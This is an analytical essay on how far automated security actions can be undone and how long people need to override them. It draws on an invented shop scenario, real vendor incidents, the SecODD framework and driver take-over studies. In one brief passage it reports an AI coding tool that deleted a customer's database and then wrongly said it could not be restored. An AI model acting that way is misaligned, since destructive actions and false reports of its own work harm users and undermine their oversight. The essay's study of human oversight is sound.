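| Fired interceptor | None after impact | Destruction and deaths if the target was friendly |

A credential is whatever proves identity to a computer, such as a password or an access key. An interceptor is a missile fired at an incoming aircraft or missile. It is at the far end of the scale because a person can no longer override the decision once the interceptor hits.

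Some designers build a similar classification into their systems. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) labels each action in advance as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) sorts automated software repairs by how they can be rolled back. These labels are useful, but they describe the command and include little about what depends on its target. For example, blocking one visitor's address for an hour hardly matters, but blocking the company that processes the shop's card payments would stop every sale.

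The migration shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the shop takes £2,000 in orders an hour. The software isolates the server at 3:00 a.m., and at 9:00 an analyst finds the mistake and releases the server in two minutes. The release works, but the shop has already missed about £12,000 in orders. Some of those customers will return, but others have already bought from a competitor.

Kang and colleagues apply an illustrative audit to the original version of this case. It passes on recovery, even though the isolation disrupted a service customers were using, because their scheme passes any organisation that has rehearsed a rollback or a safe fallback. They also measure recovery time from the start of the rollback, so the six-hour outage above would be recorded as a two-minute recovery. The company can use that figure to check whether its release procedure works, but it needs a second measurement,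 starting at execution, to know how long the mistake disrupted the service.

A playbook can easily look more reversible than it is. The classification puts this playbook in the reversible tier, but the playbook's last step freezes the accounts that programs run under, which the same classification gives as an example of a high-impact action when it affects a critical system. A playbook with two steps that are easy to reverse and one that is difficult should be classified as difficult to reverse.

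### What an override needs in order to work

Someone has to notice that the action was a mistake. According to Microsoft, Defender marks a disrupted attack with a tag and a yellow banner, and can send emails about it. An analyst can see from these notices that the software acted, but they look the same whether it stopped an intruder or a migration. Research on recovery can avoid this problem by assuming that a separate detector has already identified the harm, as Li and colleagues do.

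The person who notices a mistaken containment also needs the authority to undo it. According to Microsoft, a user with the Security Reader role in Defender for Business, the version for smaller companies, can see the details of an attack, but only a Security Administrator can release a computer or re-enable an account. A night analyst who has only the reader role must therefore call someone else to reverse the action. The restriction makes sense because an intruder who gained the power to release computers could undo every containment.

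To undo an action on a computer, an analyst needs a release command that can still reach it. Isolation normally leaves a computer connected to the security service that can release it. But some companies send all of a computer's traffic through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection to the company's own network. Microsoft warns that a computer set up this way can't reach the Defender cloud service once it is isolated. The analyst's release command then doesn't arrive. *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation*, a support page from the security company Red Canary, gives the remedy for Windows computers if a restart doesn't help. An analyst downloads a release script made for that computer, and someone transfers it there and runs it as an administrator. For a laptop in another city, this may mean talking its owner through the process or sending a technician. Automatic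 expiry could also fail if the release had to come from the cloud, but a timer on the laptop itself would still work.

An automated action against accounts can lock out the people who would reverse it. Kang and colleagues describe a second scenario, in which maintenance puts a company's clocks out of step. Employees sign in with temporary codes that depend on the correct time, so the codes start to fail. The software mistakes the failures for an attack with stolen passwords and revokes credentials across the organisation. If this locks out the security administrators, they can't restore anyone's access, including their own. An emergency account that the software cannot disable would give them another way in. Kang and colleagues require at least two independent channels for halting the software, and the same precaution makes sense for undoing its actions.

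A method for reversing the isolation of one computer may be too slow for thousands. Microsoft limits its API for releasing isolated computers to 100 requests a minute and 1,500 an hour. At one request per computer, a company that had wrongly isolated 6,000 computers would need more than three hours to release them all through the API.

Restoring an earlier state requires somebody to have saved it. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends that scripts for critical tasks write an "undo file", which records either the original state or the exact operation that would restore it. For a firewall change, this could simply be a copy of the old rule. The person reversing the change also has to know that the saved state exists. When an AI coding tool from Replit deleted a customer's database in 2025, it wrongly told him that the database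 could not be restored, although saved checkpoints later made recovery possible.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. The figure does not cover commercial security products. The survey also recommends linking every external effect to the record that justified it. If an analyst discovered that a faulty detection rule had isolated the shop's server, they could then use these links to find every other computer it had isolated, instead of waiting for each owner to complain.

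Finally, the people who will use an undo need to rehearse it beforehand. Kang and colleagues want every reversible action to come with a tested rollback that specifies the privileges required, the order of the steps and how to check that it worked. The online shop could rehearse by isolating a test server behind the company's VPN and asking the night analyst to reconnect it. If the release command never arrives or the analyst lacks the right role, the company finds out while customers can still place orders.

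## Four security failures and how far each was reversed

The shop's migration is invented, but four real failures between 2023 and 2026 left customers waiting for someone to reverse what software had done to them. In all four, a company had to withdraw the cause, which means removing the fault that does the damage, for instance by replacing a bad detection rule. That protects the computers and accounts the fault hasn't reached yet. Somebody also had to restore the victims by getting the affected people and machines working again. Those doing this could undo some of the damage and compensate for some of the rest.

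A supplier can withdraw the cause of a failure within an hour and still have customers who can't work a week later. If it announces only that it has fixed the problem, customers should ask whether it has just withdrawn the cause or also got everyone working again.

### Deleted shortcuts in Microsoft Defender, 2023

On Friday 13 January 2023, Microsoft Defender began deleting shortcuts from customers' Windows computers. A shortcut is the file behind an icon in the Start menu, on the taskbar or on the desktop. Deleting one leaves the program installed but removes the usual way of opening it.

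*Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023) is Microsoft's account of the deletions. They came from an optional rule that limits what macros, small programs inside Office documents, can do in Windows. A routine update to Defender's detection patterns made the rule match harmless files, most of them shortcuts. Only customers who had set the rule to block and had installed one of four faulty updates lost files. The rule has an audit mode, which records matches without acting on them, and Microsoft advised customers to switch to it while the fault lasted. A company already using audit mode would have kept its shortcuts and found many false positives in its records.

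The problem started at 08:51 UTC, according to the status page of AppRiver (2023), a reseller. Microsoft had noticed by the next day, 14 January, when it published recovery instructions. Woodgate gives neither the time Microsoft noticed nor the time it released the corrected update.

Installing that update stopped the deletions but did not restore the shortcuts already deleted. Neowin's *Microsoft says it can't restore Defender-deleted shortcuts on Windows 11 and 10* reported that Microsoft had told customers it could not restore them on their behalf. Administrators quoted in *Latest Defender Update KB2267602 Bug Deletes Shortcuts* (2023) found that the deleted shortcuts had never gone to quarantine, so the usual way of undoing a deletion did not work either.

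Microsoft instead gave administrators a script to run on each computer. It recreated Start menu links for what Woodgate calls "a significant sub-set of the affected applications". Later versions also searched older copies of files, which Windows keeps only in some cases. Administrators could add other programs to the script's list by hand, or repair each application separately. Some wrote their own fixes because they had trouble with Microsoft's, according to ITPro's *Microsoft releases scripts to restore shortcuts deleted in faulty Windows Defender update*. Microsoft was still improving the script on 23 January, ten days after the deletions began.

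To find the damage, customers on the more expensive plans could search all their computers for blocked files with one query, but customers on Defender for Business had to run a script on individual machines. Woodgate does not say how many shortcuts were never recovered. A shortcut was probably permanently lost if Windows had kept no copy and the program was not on the script's list. Its owner could make a new one if they remembered what it had opened.

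Defender made a similar mistake in 2026, but the recovery was far easier. After an update on 30 April, it classified two root certificates from DigiCert, a company that issues certificates, as malware. Windows uses root certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust. *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Defender removed the DigiCert certificates in some cases. PiunikaWeb (2026) found on 3 May that a further update had taken them out of quarantine and restored them to Windows's list of trusted certificates. DigiCert's statement, *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware* (Hanspal, 2026), likewise told customers to expect automatic restoration once they had updated.

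In the certificate case, a single update withdrew the false detection and restored the certificates, which Defender had kept after removing them. But some people had believed the alert and reinstalled their operating system, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft Defender flags DigiCert root certificates as malware in false positive* (2026). Microsoft could not give back the time and any files they lost by reinstalling.

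### CrowdStrike's faulty update, 2024

CrowdStrike's security product Falcon runs a program called a sensor on each computer it protects. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows sensors an update meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). A defect in the update crashed Windows. More than eight million devices stopped working, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

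A faulty update caused the crash. Falcon had not classified the computers as infected or contained them, so the crash was not an automated security action, and an analyst with a veto over containment could not have prevented it. The case matters here because CrowdStrike published times for both the withdrawal of the update and the recovery of the computers, and they are very far apart.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. It must have noticed the problem before then, and the owners of the crashed machines may well have noticed sooner. The withdrawal spared computers that had not yet received the update. It also helped those that had received it but could stay running long enough to download the corrected file. For computers that crashed again before they could download it, CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* offered a separate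 workaround.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) tracked the recovery by comparing the number of Windows sensors online with the number before the update. More than 97 per cent were online on the afternoon of 24 July, nearly six days after the crash. Although CrowdStrike had withdrawn the update in a little over an hour, its customers did not reach about 99 per cent until the afternoon of 29 July, almost eleven days after the crash.

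These percentages count all Windows sensors, including those that never crashed, so they don't show what share of the crashed machines had been repaired. If 100 of a company's 1,000 computers crashed and it repaired 70, it could report 97 per cent online while 30 of the crashed machines still didn't work. CrowdStrike also normally sees the number of connected sensors vary by about 1 per cent from week to week, so a figure of 99 per cent can't show whether anyone was still waiting for a repair.

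McAfee's customers had faced the same obstacle fourteen years earlier, after an actual false positive. On 21 April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software began identifying svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs, as a virus. *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a notice from US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, reports that the error occurred on computers running one version of Windows XP. When the software tried to remove the file, computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection.

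Many companies distributed McAfee's updates from a central management tool. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* noted at the time that this tool had apparently helped the bad update spread faster but couldn't deliver a fix, because the damaged computers had dropped off the network. McAfee released a corrected update and, on 22 April, a repair tool that restored the missing file, according to eWeek's *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*. Someone still had to get the repair tool onto the damaged computers another way, because they couldn't download it.

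In both failures, computers received the fault over the network, but once broken they could not receive the repair that way. An isolated laptop behind a VPN has the same problem on a smaller scale.

### The Microsoft Entra lockouts, 2025

Employees of many organisations sign in to their work accounts through Microsoft Entra ID. The service can raise an account's risk rating when it finds signs that someone has stolen the password, and an organisation can set it to block accounts with a high rating. Over the Easter weekend of April 2025, it blocked people whose passwords did not appear to have been stolen.

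Reports at the time disagreed about what had gone wrong. Microsoft gave customers its explanation through its support team, and several outlets reproduced the text. According to that statement, Microsoft discovered on Friday 18 April that its internal logs contained copies of some users' refresh tokens, instead of only the usual descriptive details about them. A refresh token lets a user stay signed in without entering the password again, so anyone who obtained a copy might be able to use the account. Microsoft corrected the logging and cancelled the copied tokens as a precaution, which accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked.

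Cancelling the tokens was therefore a deliberate protective step, and by Microsoft's account it had a sound reason, but the alerts were a mistake. A user who had lost only a token could have signed in again, while one with a false alert could find the account blocked.

Many administrators blamed a new Microsoft program called MACE Credential Revocation, which had appeared in their systems just before the alerts. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) attributes this explanation to Microsoft too, but the statement it quotes does not mention MACE. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) gives a first-hand account of a lockout in which the audit log, a record of changes to the account, showed MACE resetting the date from which refresh tokens were valid. Both explanations could therefore be correct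 if MACE was the tool Microsoft used to cancel the tokens, though Microsoft's statement does not confirm this.

Microsoft put the alerts between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Sunday 20 April. The author's audit log records the change at 05:01 UTC on Saturday 19 April, and the author was already locked out that morning. The logged time is within Microsoft's range of hours but a day earlier. Microsoft may have written the wrong date, or there may have been more than one batch of alerts. The log is better evidence of when that one account was changed, since it recorded the change when it happened.

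The discrepancy could have affected the recovery. Administrators could restore access by marking a user as safe, and Petri advised them to check when Entra had last updated the user's risk rating so that they would clear only accounts affected by the error. An administrator who relied on Microsoft's dates and cleared only Sunday's alerts would have left the users flagged on Saturday locked out. Clearing every alert from the weekend would have let those users back in, but might also have cleared an account that someone really had broken into.

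Resetting the password was the slower and safer choice. The Office 365 article describes doing so despite suspecting a false positive. Some of the blocked users signed in without a password, which made a leaked password an unlikely explanation, but administrators had to work this out themselves. The Office 365 article also reports finding nothing about the problem on Microsoft's service health page. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025) reports that Microsoft told one customer about a regional outage that nobody had recorded.

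Microsoft later told TechRadar that it had "mitigated the issue" and notified all affected customers. It did not say when everyone could sign in again. An organisation with an administrator on duty could have cleared its users within minutes of understanding the alerts, while one that had closed for Easter might not have started until Tuesday. The holiday also meant fewer people were trying to work.

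### Google Cloud's suspension of Railway, 2026

Railway runs websites and other programs for software developers. It rents some of its computers from Google Cloud and some from AWS, and owns the rest. On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud suspended Railway's account, and within half an hour the resulting outage was spreading to programs that did not run on Google's computers.

Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes the suspension as an error in an automated action that affected many Google Cloud accounts. Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ published *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026). TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) reports, without naming a source, that Google was responding to a surge of abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and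 had warned the users concerned. But Khanduri and De Arkland write that Google did not contact individual customers beforehand. If TechRadar's source is right about the abuse, Google's software, like the security software in the shop's case, cut off a legitimate business because it looked like an attacker.

Railway's monitoring raised an alarm at 22:10 UTC. Its engineers had identified the suspension by 22:19 and sent Google an urgent request at 22:22. Google restored access to the account at 22:29. The report elsewhere gives 22:20 as the time of the suspension, which can't be right if engineers had already found it by 22:19. The suspension therefore probably lasted about 19 minutes, although TechRadar, using the later time, puts it at nine.

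Google lifted the suspension quickly. But the suspension had stopped Railway's computers at Google and made its disks unavailable, and lifting it did not start them again. The outage began to spread six minutes after Google restored the account.

Railway's customers had programs running on AWS and on Railway's own machines, which Google had not touched. Railway's network used a list of where each program was running to direct visitors to it. The master list was on Google's computers, and other parts of the network kept temporary copies, which started to expire at 22:35. The programs were still running, but visitors got an error because the network could no longer look up where to send them. At the worst point, nobody could reach any program Railway hosted, no matter whose computers it ran on.

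The disks were ready again by 23:54, and the network was carrying traffic at 01:38. Railway then had to hold back its customers' queued updates, because running them all at once could have overloaded the system. The burst of repeated requests also led GitHub, where developers store code, to limit Railway's connections, which stopped some users from signing in. Railway's control panel came back at 02:55. The company moved from repairing the system to monitoring it at 06:14, about eight hours after the first alarm, and declared the incident over at 07:58.

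Khanduri and De Arkland accept responsibility for the design that let one supplier's action take down everything. This seems fair, because although Google's error started the outage, most of the eight hours came after Google had reversed it. The report leaves open whether Google also caused some of the delay in restoring the network. Railway plans to spread the master list and its databases across suppliers and to keep Google only as a backup.

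Customers could not get that time back. InfoQ notes that they also could not reach their database backups while the control panel was down, so anyone who wanted to move elsewhere during the outage might have had no recent data to take. One customer told InfoQ's readers that they had made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud service the next day. Railway lost that customer even though Google had lifted the suspension within minutes.

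### What the companies recovered

The table measures each time from the start of the failure.

| Measure | Defender shortcuts, 2023 | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Entra, 2025 | Railway, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Deleted harmless shortcuts | Crashed more than eight million devices | Raised false alerts that blocked accounts | Suspended a hosting company's account |
| Time until people noticed | By the next day | Under 78 minutes | The same morning, for one user | Almost at once |
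| Time until the company withdrew the cause | Not published | 78 minutes | About 5 hours, by Microsoft's dates | About 19 minutes |
| Time until users were working again | More than 10 days for some, probably | Nearly 11 days to reach about 99 per cent | Depended on each administrator | About 8 hours |
| What nobody recovered | Shortcuts with no saved copy | Work missed during the crashes | Work missed during the lockouts | Eight hours of service and at least one customer |

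The gaps in the table make it harder to judge an override. Microsoft published a corrected Defender update and a repair script, but no figure for how many customers had recovered their shortcuts. CrowdStrike published its progress only for sensors. A supplier can easily count its own sensors but cannot directly tell when a customer's business has returned to normal.

Four failures also can't show how often automated security actions go wrong. That would require a count of all such actions, including the ones that correctly stopped an attack, and none of these companies published one. McAfee said in 2010 that its bad update had affected about 0.5 per cent of its corporate customers, according to CIO's *McAfee's DAT 5958 debacle goes on*, but that figure doesn't measure how many of McAfee's other updates or detections were wrong.

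These cases became well known because they affected many people and were hard to repair, so they make reversal look harder than it usually is. Smaller errors get much less attention. In February 2026, the security company SentinelOne corrected a false rating for one file and told all its customers' sensors to allow the file. The main public record is a short entry on its status page, *Elevated False Positive Alert Activity* (2026). In September, Defender blocked links to Google's search results, and Microsoft took about seven and a half hours to fix the error, according to Pplware's *Microsoft Defender falha e bloqueia o Google no Windows e Office 365*. When an analyst wrongly isolates one laptop and releases it five minutes later, there may be no public record.

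All four failures also began with a supplier, and the customers had little or no chance to object before the damage occurred. None involved an analyst who had ten minutes to veto a proposed isolation. The failures are good evidence of how long repairs can take after an override, but they can't show how many mistakes an analyst would have caught beforehand.

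## How long a person needs to intervene

An analyst with ten minutes to veto the isolation of the shop's server can prevent the outage only by learning of the migration in time. The intervention time runs from the first notice to a person until that person's override takes effect. If it is longer than the veto window, the veto comes too late. If the server has already been isolated by mistake, the intervention time determines how much longer it stays isolated after the first notice.

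### From the first notice to the override

Suppose the alert reaches the security operations center at 2:00 p.m. on a working day, while the analyst on duty is finishing another case. The software will isolate the server at 2:10 unless somebody objects.

| Part | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The analyst sees the alert | 3 |
| Opening the case | The analyst signs in and loads the evidence | 1 |
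| Understanding | The analyst works out which server it is, calls the storage team and learns about the migration | 7 |
| Deciding | The analyst concludes that isolation would be a mistake | 1 |
| Acting | The analyst finds the right control and confirms the veto | 1 |
| Taking effect | The software receives the veto | A few seconds |

The analyst's veto arrived at 2:13, three minutes after the server went offline. Deciding took only a minute, but finding out what the server was doing took seven, more than half of the total time. A louder alarm would have saved at most three minutes. A link from the alert to the company's list of planned changes might have saved most of the seven, if someone had listed the migration.

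The slowest part of an intervention varies, so a company that knows only the total time can't tell which part to shorten. At 3:00 a.m., noticing the problem may take longest, because a phone call has to wake someone, who then has to find a laptop. When the action has already run, the last part, undoing it, may take longest, as when the release command can't reach an isolated laptop behind a VPN.

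Many SOCs track mean time to acknowledge, which counts only the time until an analyst accepts an alert. In the example, it would be about four minutes, within the ten-minute window, even though the veto failed.

### Why the average misleads

Suppose the company has logged twenty requests to isolate a server. Fourteen responses took effect within ten minutes, so on this record the chance of a response in time is 14 out of 20, or 0.70. Five others took 14, 18, 25, 40 and 70 minutes, and one request never got an answer.

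If the fourteen quick responses took five minutes on average, the average for all nineteen answers is about twelve and a half minutes. A manager who chose a fifteen-minute window based on that average would still miss five of the twenty requests. Catching nineteen would require a 70-minute window. The average also understates the delay because it leaves out the request that nobody answered.

A window protects the server only if the analyst responds before it closes. When an analyst answers in two minutes of a ten-minute window, the eight minutes left over can't be given to a colleague who needs twenty. How well a window works therefore depends on how many responses take longer than the window allows.

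In this log, the slow responses also cluster at night:

| Shift | Requests | Answered within ten minutes | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 12 | 11 | 0.92 |
| Night | 8 | 3 | 0.38 |
| Both | 20 | 14 | 0.70 |

The combined figure of 0.70 is not accurate for either shift. It would have been higher if more of the alerts had come by day, even if nobody had answered any faster, and the lower figure applies to an attack at night. The one late daytime response took 14 minutes, so a slightly longer window would have covered all twelve daytime requests. At night, one of the eight requests got no answer at all, so a longer window could have covered at most seven. To cover requests like that one, the company would need a second person to call.

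Twenty responses are also too few to show reliably how often people respond in time. A day shift that answered only 80 per cent of requests in time would still have about a 7 per cent chance of answering twelve out of twelve in time. The company would need 59 on-time responses in a row to show, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, that at least 95 per cent arrive in time. A small company might take years to collect that many real requests for one kind of action, and longer if it counted the night shift separately.

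### SecODD's time limits and its 95 per cent test

Under SecODD, a framework by Kang and colleagues, software may act only if a person can override it in time. The framework borrows from the rules for automated cars, where the operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a car may drive itself. A company's security ODD lists which assets its software may act on, when it may act, how sensitive the data may be and which responses it may use.

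In one example, during normal supervised operation, the software may isolate computers that customers do not depend on. It goes back to only giving advice whenever its information about planned changes is missing or out of date. That rule could still miss the unrecorded migration, because a schedule that lacks one entry may look complete.

Within the ODD, the software is always in one of four control states:

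| Control state | What the software may do | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Propose an action | Approves it before it runs |
| Reversible automated | Act, if a rollback fits within a time limit | Can override the action and roll it back |
| High-impact automated | Take serious actions that the company has authorised in advance | Must review each action afterwards |
| Halt | Almost nothing | Can trigger this state through at least two channels |

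SecODD sets one time limit for a qualified person to override an action and another for the company to restore the system (rollback). If an analyst overrides the isolation of the shop's server within five minutes but engineers need a day to sort out the half-moved files, the company would meet the first limit and probably miss the second. If a rehearsed rollback fails or takes too long, the software loses its authority to act until the company has tested the rollback again.

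Kang and colleagues give both limits only as symbols, so each company has to set its own values. They come closest to a figure in their example of a reversible action, isolating a single computer, which someone can undo "within minutes".

The intervention probability is the chance that a qualified person overrides the action within the override limit:

P(s, t) = Pr(qualified override within the limit | s, t)

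Here *s* is the control state and *t* is the time. Because the probability depends on the time, a company can calculate it separately for day and night, as in the log above. Kang and colleagues would estimate the probability from logs of acknowledged alerts, records of who was on call and the availability of the override channel.

Acknowledgement logs can understate the time a person needs to intervene, because they record only when someone opened the request. The analyst in the 2:00 p.m. example opened it nine minutes before managing to veto it. Ordinary response logs can also understate the time, because most responses may be confirmations of an isolation. A veto may take longer, since the analyst first has to find the innocent explanation.

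SecODD's test requires 95 per cent of overrides to arrive within the limit. If the company counts every unanswered request as late, this is the same as requiring an intervention probability of at least 0.95. In the example, the night shift falls well short of that and the day shift just misses it. If the company counts only the overrides that happened, the test leaves out unanswered requests. Kang and colleagues do not say which method to use. They also require two people to approve high-impact actions that affect identities, customer-facing systems or policies shared between organisations.

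The intervention probability also enters a score for how far the company running the software is accountable after an incident:

L = α × (action outside the ODD) + β × (1 − P) + γ × (due-care conditions broken)

The first and last brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The weights α, β and γ are policy choices. The due-care conditions include tamper-evident logs and rehearsed overrides. For the shop, 1 − P is about 0.08 by day and 0.62 at night, so the same mistake makes the middle term more than seven times as large at night. A company that took the score seriously would have reason to staff its night shift better or limit what the software can do on its own after hours.

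Kang and colleagues evaluated SecODD on two invented scenarios and measured nothing in a working SOC. The original version of the migration passes the override test because they assumed timely overrides. The scenario with the faulty clocks fails because the software brought in a person only after it had revoked everyone's credentials. Kang and colleagues describe their thresholds, including the 95 per cent, as defaults that companies can change, and they want to calibrate them with data from real SOCs and override drills. SecODD is useful as a specification of what a company should log, but it provides no evidence of how long analysts take to intervene.

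### How quickly drivers take back control

Researchers have measured intervention times much more thoroughly in cars. Some automated cars drive themselves until they meet a situation they can't handle, then signal the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long this takes, with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. The time ran from the signal, or from the hazard if there was no signal, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

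The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers generally took longer when they had more time. In studies that compared a long time budget with a short one, the long budget added 1.35 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers with time to spare don't hurry, and may check their mirrors or adjust their seat first.

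Drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer to take over. Drivers were a second faster the second time they had to do it. They responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual signal, though only a few studies tested this. These times don't transfer to a SOC, where the analyst may have to call another department. The effects of distraction, practice and type of alert are more likely to carry over, and they suggest that a SOC should rehearse vetoes and not rely on a silent banner to alert analysts when one may be needed.

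Zhang and colleagues warn that the number of crashes depends on the slowest drivers, not the average ones. Reaction times tended to vary more in conditions with slower averages (a correlation of 0.82), so the average gives some indication of how slow the slowest drivers may be. But the studies' averages exclude participants who never reacted, just as the shop's average excludes the unanswered request. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to recommend a safe amount of time.

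The conclusions of earlier, smaller reviews were less cautious. In 2015, Radlmayr and Bengler concluded from eleven studies that a fully distracted driver needed at least seven seconds. In 2017, Walch and colleagues considered ten seconds adequate, though they noted that this depended on the driver and the situation.

A person can take over quickly and still respond poorly. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload took over fast and then braked or steered dangerously hard. Radlmayr and Bengler found that longer time budgets were associated with slower take-overs but better driving afterwards. A SOC that logs only response times would not detect this problem. An analyst who clicks "Cancel" with five seconds left, without having reached the storage team, has acted in time but might leave real ransomware running.

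### The ten-second rule in cars

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets a legal minimum for the time a driver is given to take over from an automated vehicle. It covers vehicles that keep to their lane automatically at up to 130 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. When the driver has to take over, the vehicle must issue a request and keep driving in the meantime. Within four seconds, it must make the request more insistent. If the driver still does not respond, the vehicle brings itself to a stop, starting no sooner than ten seconds after the request.

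A driver normally gets at least ten seconds to take over, but after a severe failure the vehicle may begin the stop immediately. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway route, the vehicle must request a takeover early enough to come to a complete stop beforehand if nobody takes over. The regulation provides for the automatic stop because some drivers may not be ready in time.

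The vehicle must also check that the driver is able to respond, even when no takeover is needed. It must detect at least two signs of this, such as blinking or using the controls, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't, it gives a warning and, no more than 15 seconds later, prompts the driver to take over. It also gives this prompt if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. After any such prompt, it switches off films and other entertainment on its own screens.

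A veto window could use a similar check. The software might ask the night analyst to confirm every half hour that they are at their desk, and a missed confirmation would show that nobody was available to veto a decision. The company could then have another rule ready before the next alert, instead of discovering the absence when a veto window expires without a response. This would suit a staffed night shift but not an analyst who is on call at home and allowed to sleep.

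The two cases differ in what happens when nobody responds. The car stops in its lane, which is usually the less dangerous option, although a stationary car on a motorway has its own risks. If nobody vetoes the isolation of the shop's server, the software goes ahead with it, even though somebody might have wanted to prevent it.

### Losing track while the software works

Part of the time a person needs to intervene is spent catching up on what is happening. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this in a navigation task that people did with an expert system, a program that supplies decisions in a specialised field. When the system failed, people with less situation awareness were slower to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris thought people had most likely lost awareness because they had gone from actively working on the task to passively watching it. How much awareness they lost depended heavily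 on how much control they had kept.

An analyst who has handled alerts from the shop all afternoon may already know that the storage team is busy with the server. A colleague who has only watched the software close those alerts has to start from the beginning, and most of the extra time falls in the "understanding" part of the table. A SOC can't use the experiment to work out how many minutes to add, because a navigation task has little in common with investigating a server.

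*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved and reduce this problem. A SOC could apply the idea by leaving some alerts for analysts to investigate themselves, even when the software could handle them. That would take time analysts could spend on vetoes, so it makes most sense on quiet shifts.

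### Response times in security operations centres

Published times for SOCs vary so much that they must describe different things. Respondents to *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a survey by the security vendor Prophet Security, reported an average of roughly 75 minutes to investigate an alert. Those who used AI said it saved them about a third of the time on average, which would still leave about 50 minutes. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) gives one to five minutes as the typical time available for an alert, with thousands of alerts reaching a team each day.

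The five-minute and 75-minute figures can't both apply to every alert. Handling 2,000 alerts a day would take more than 300 eight-hour shifts at 75 minutes per alert, compared with about 21 at five minutes. The shorter time is probably for a first look, and the longer one for a full investigation of the few alerts that need it. If so, a ten-minute veto window would give an analyst time for a first look but not a full investigation.

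*From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security operations centers, reports that there is no standard way to measure how much work an alert takes, and that most industry figures give elapsed time instead. An alert that needs five minutes of work may wait an hour for someone to start. A veto window has to cover both the wait and the work, so a company that bases it only on the work will make it too short.

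In the same model, sorting an alert takes 20 per cent of the work, analysing it 50 per cent and writing it up 30 per cent. If that division held for Prophet Security's 75 minutes, an analyst would reach a conclusion after about 52 minutes and spend the rest writing it up. This figure is rough because the division is an assumption, though experienced practitioners reviewed it, and the 75 minutes come from people's own estimates.

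None of these figures separates day from night or gives the share of alerts that analysts answer within ten minutes. Many of the usual measures, such as mean time to acknowledge and mean time to respond, are averages, which can't show whether a given window would leave analysts enough time to intervene. To find that out, a company has to log its own response times.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) provides some evidence on the quality of analysts' answers. Its 148 participants investigated two simulated alerts, one about publicly accessible cloud storage and one about failed sign-ins. Some worked by hand, while others used a product from Dropzone AI.

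| Result | By hand | With the AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusion, storage alert | 68% | 97% |
| Correct conclusion, sign-in alert | 63% | 85% |
| Fall in completeness from first alert to second | 29% | 16% |

The group with the AI product was also 45 per cent faster on one alert and 61 per cent faster on the other. The Cloud Security Alliance attributes the fall in completeness to fatigue, but the second alert was of a different kind, and participants may have found it harder to cover every step. The study also recommends the kind of product it tested, so the comparison between the groups deserves some caution. The error rate of the people working by hand is more useful here. About a third of them reached the wrong conclusion on each alert, and any of them who responded promptly would still have counted as a success in a log of response times.

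### How much time is enough

The simplest rule is a fixed minimum, such as the ten seconds in the UN's rule for cars. An inspector can test whether a car waits ten seconds, but not whether it waits "long enough". A fixed minimum also stops a supplier from cutting the time further to make its product look faster, and analysts always know at least how long they have.

A single minimum time is hard to set because it has to fit every decision. Taking over a car is a fairly similar task each time, while a SOC may have to decide about one laptop or every employee's account. Ten minutes might be plenty for the laptop but far too short for the accounts if the analyst has to find whoever maintains the company's clocks. A minimum long enough for the hardest decision would also delay the easy ones, and a real attacker would benefit from each delay. Even for driving, Zhang and colleagues did not think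 that 129 studies could support a general figure.

Kang and colleagues instead propose testing each limit against measured responses. Such a test would have shown the shop's owners that their window nearly worked by day and mostly failed at night. If the log also recorded each part of the intervention time, the owners could see whether to improve the alarm or the information in the alert.

However, measured times depend on the conditions under which they were recorded. If analysts behave like drivers and use the time they have, a log from a ten-minute window can't show how they would perform with five minutes or thirty. The log may also omit the slowest responses, as happened in the driving studies, where a collision ended the measurement. Under a veto window, an analyst who sees that the action has already run may never record an answer.

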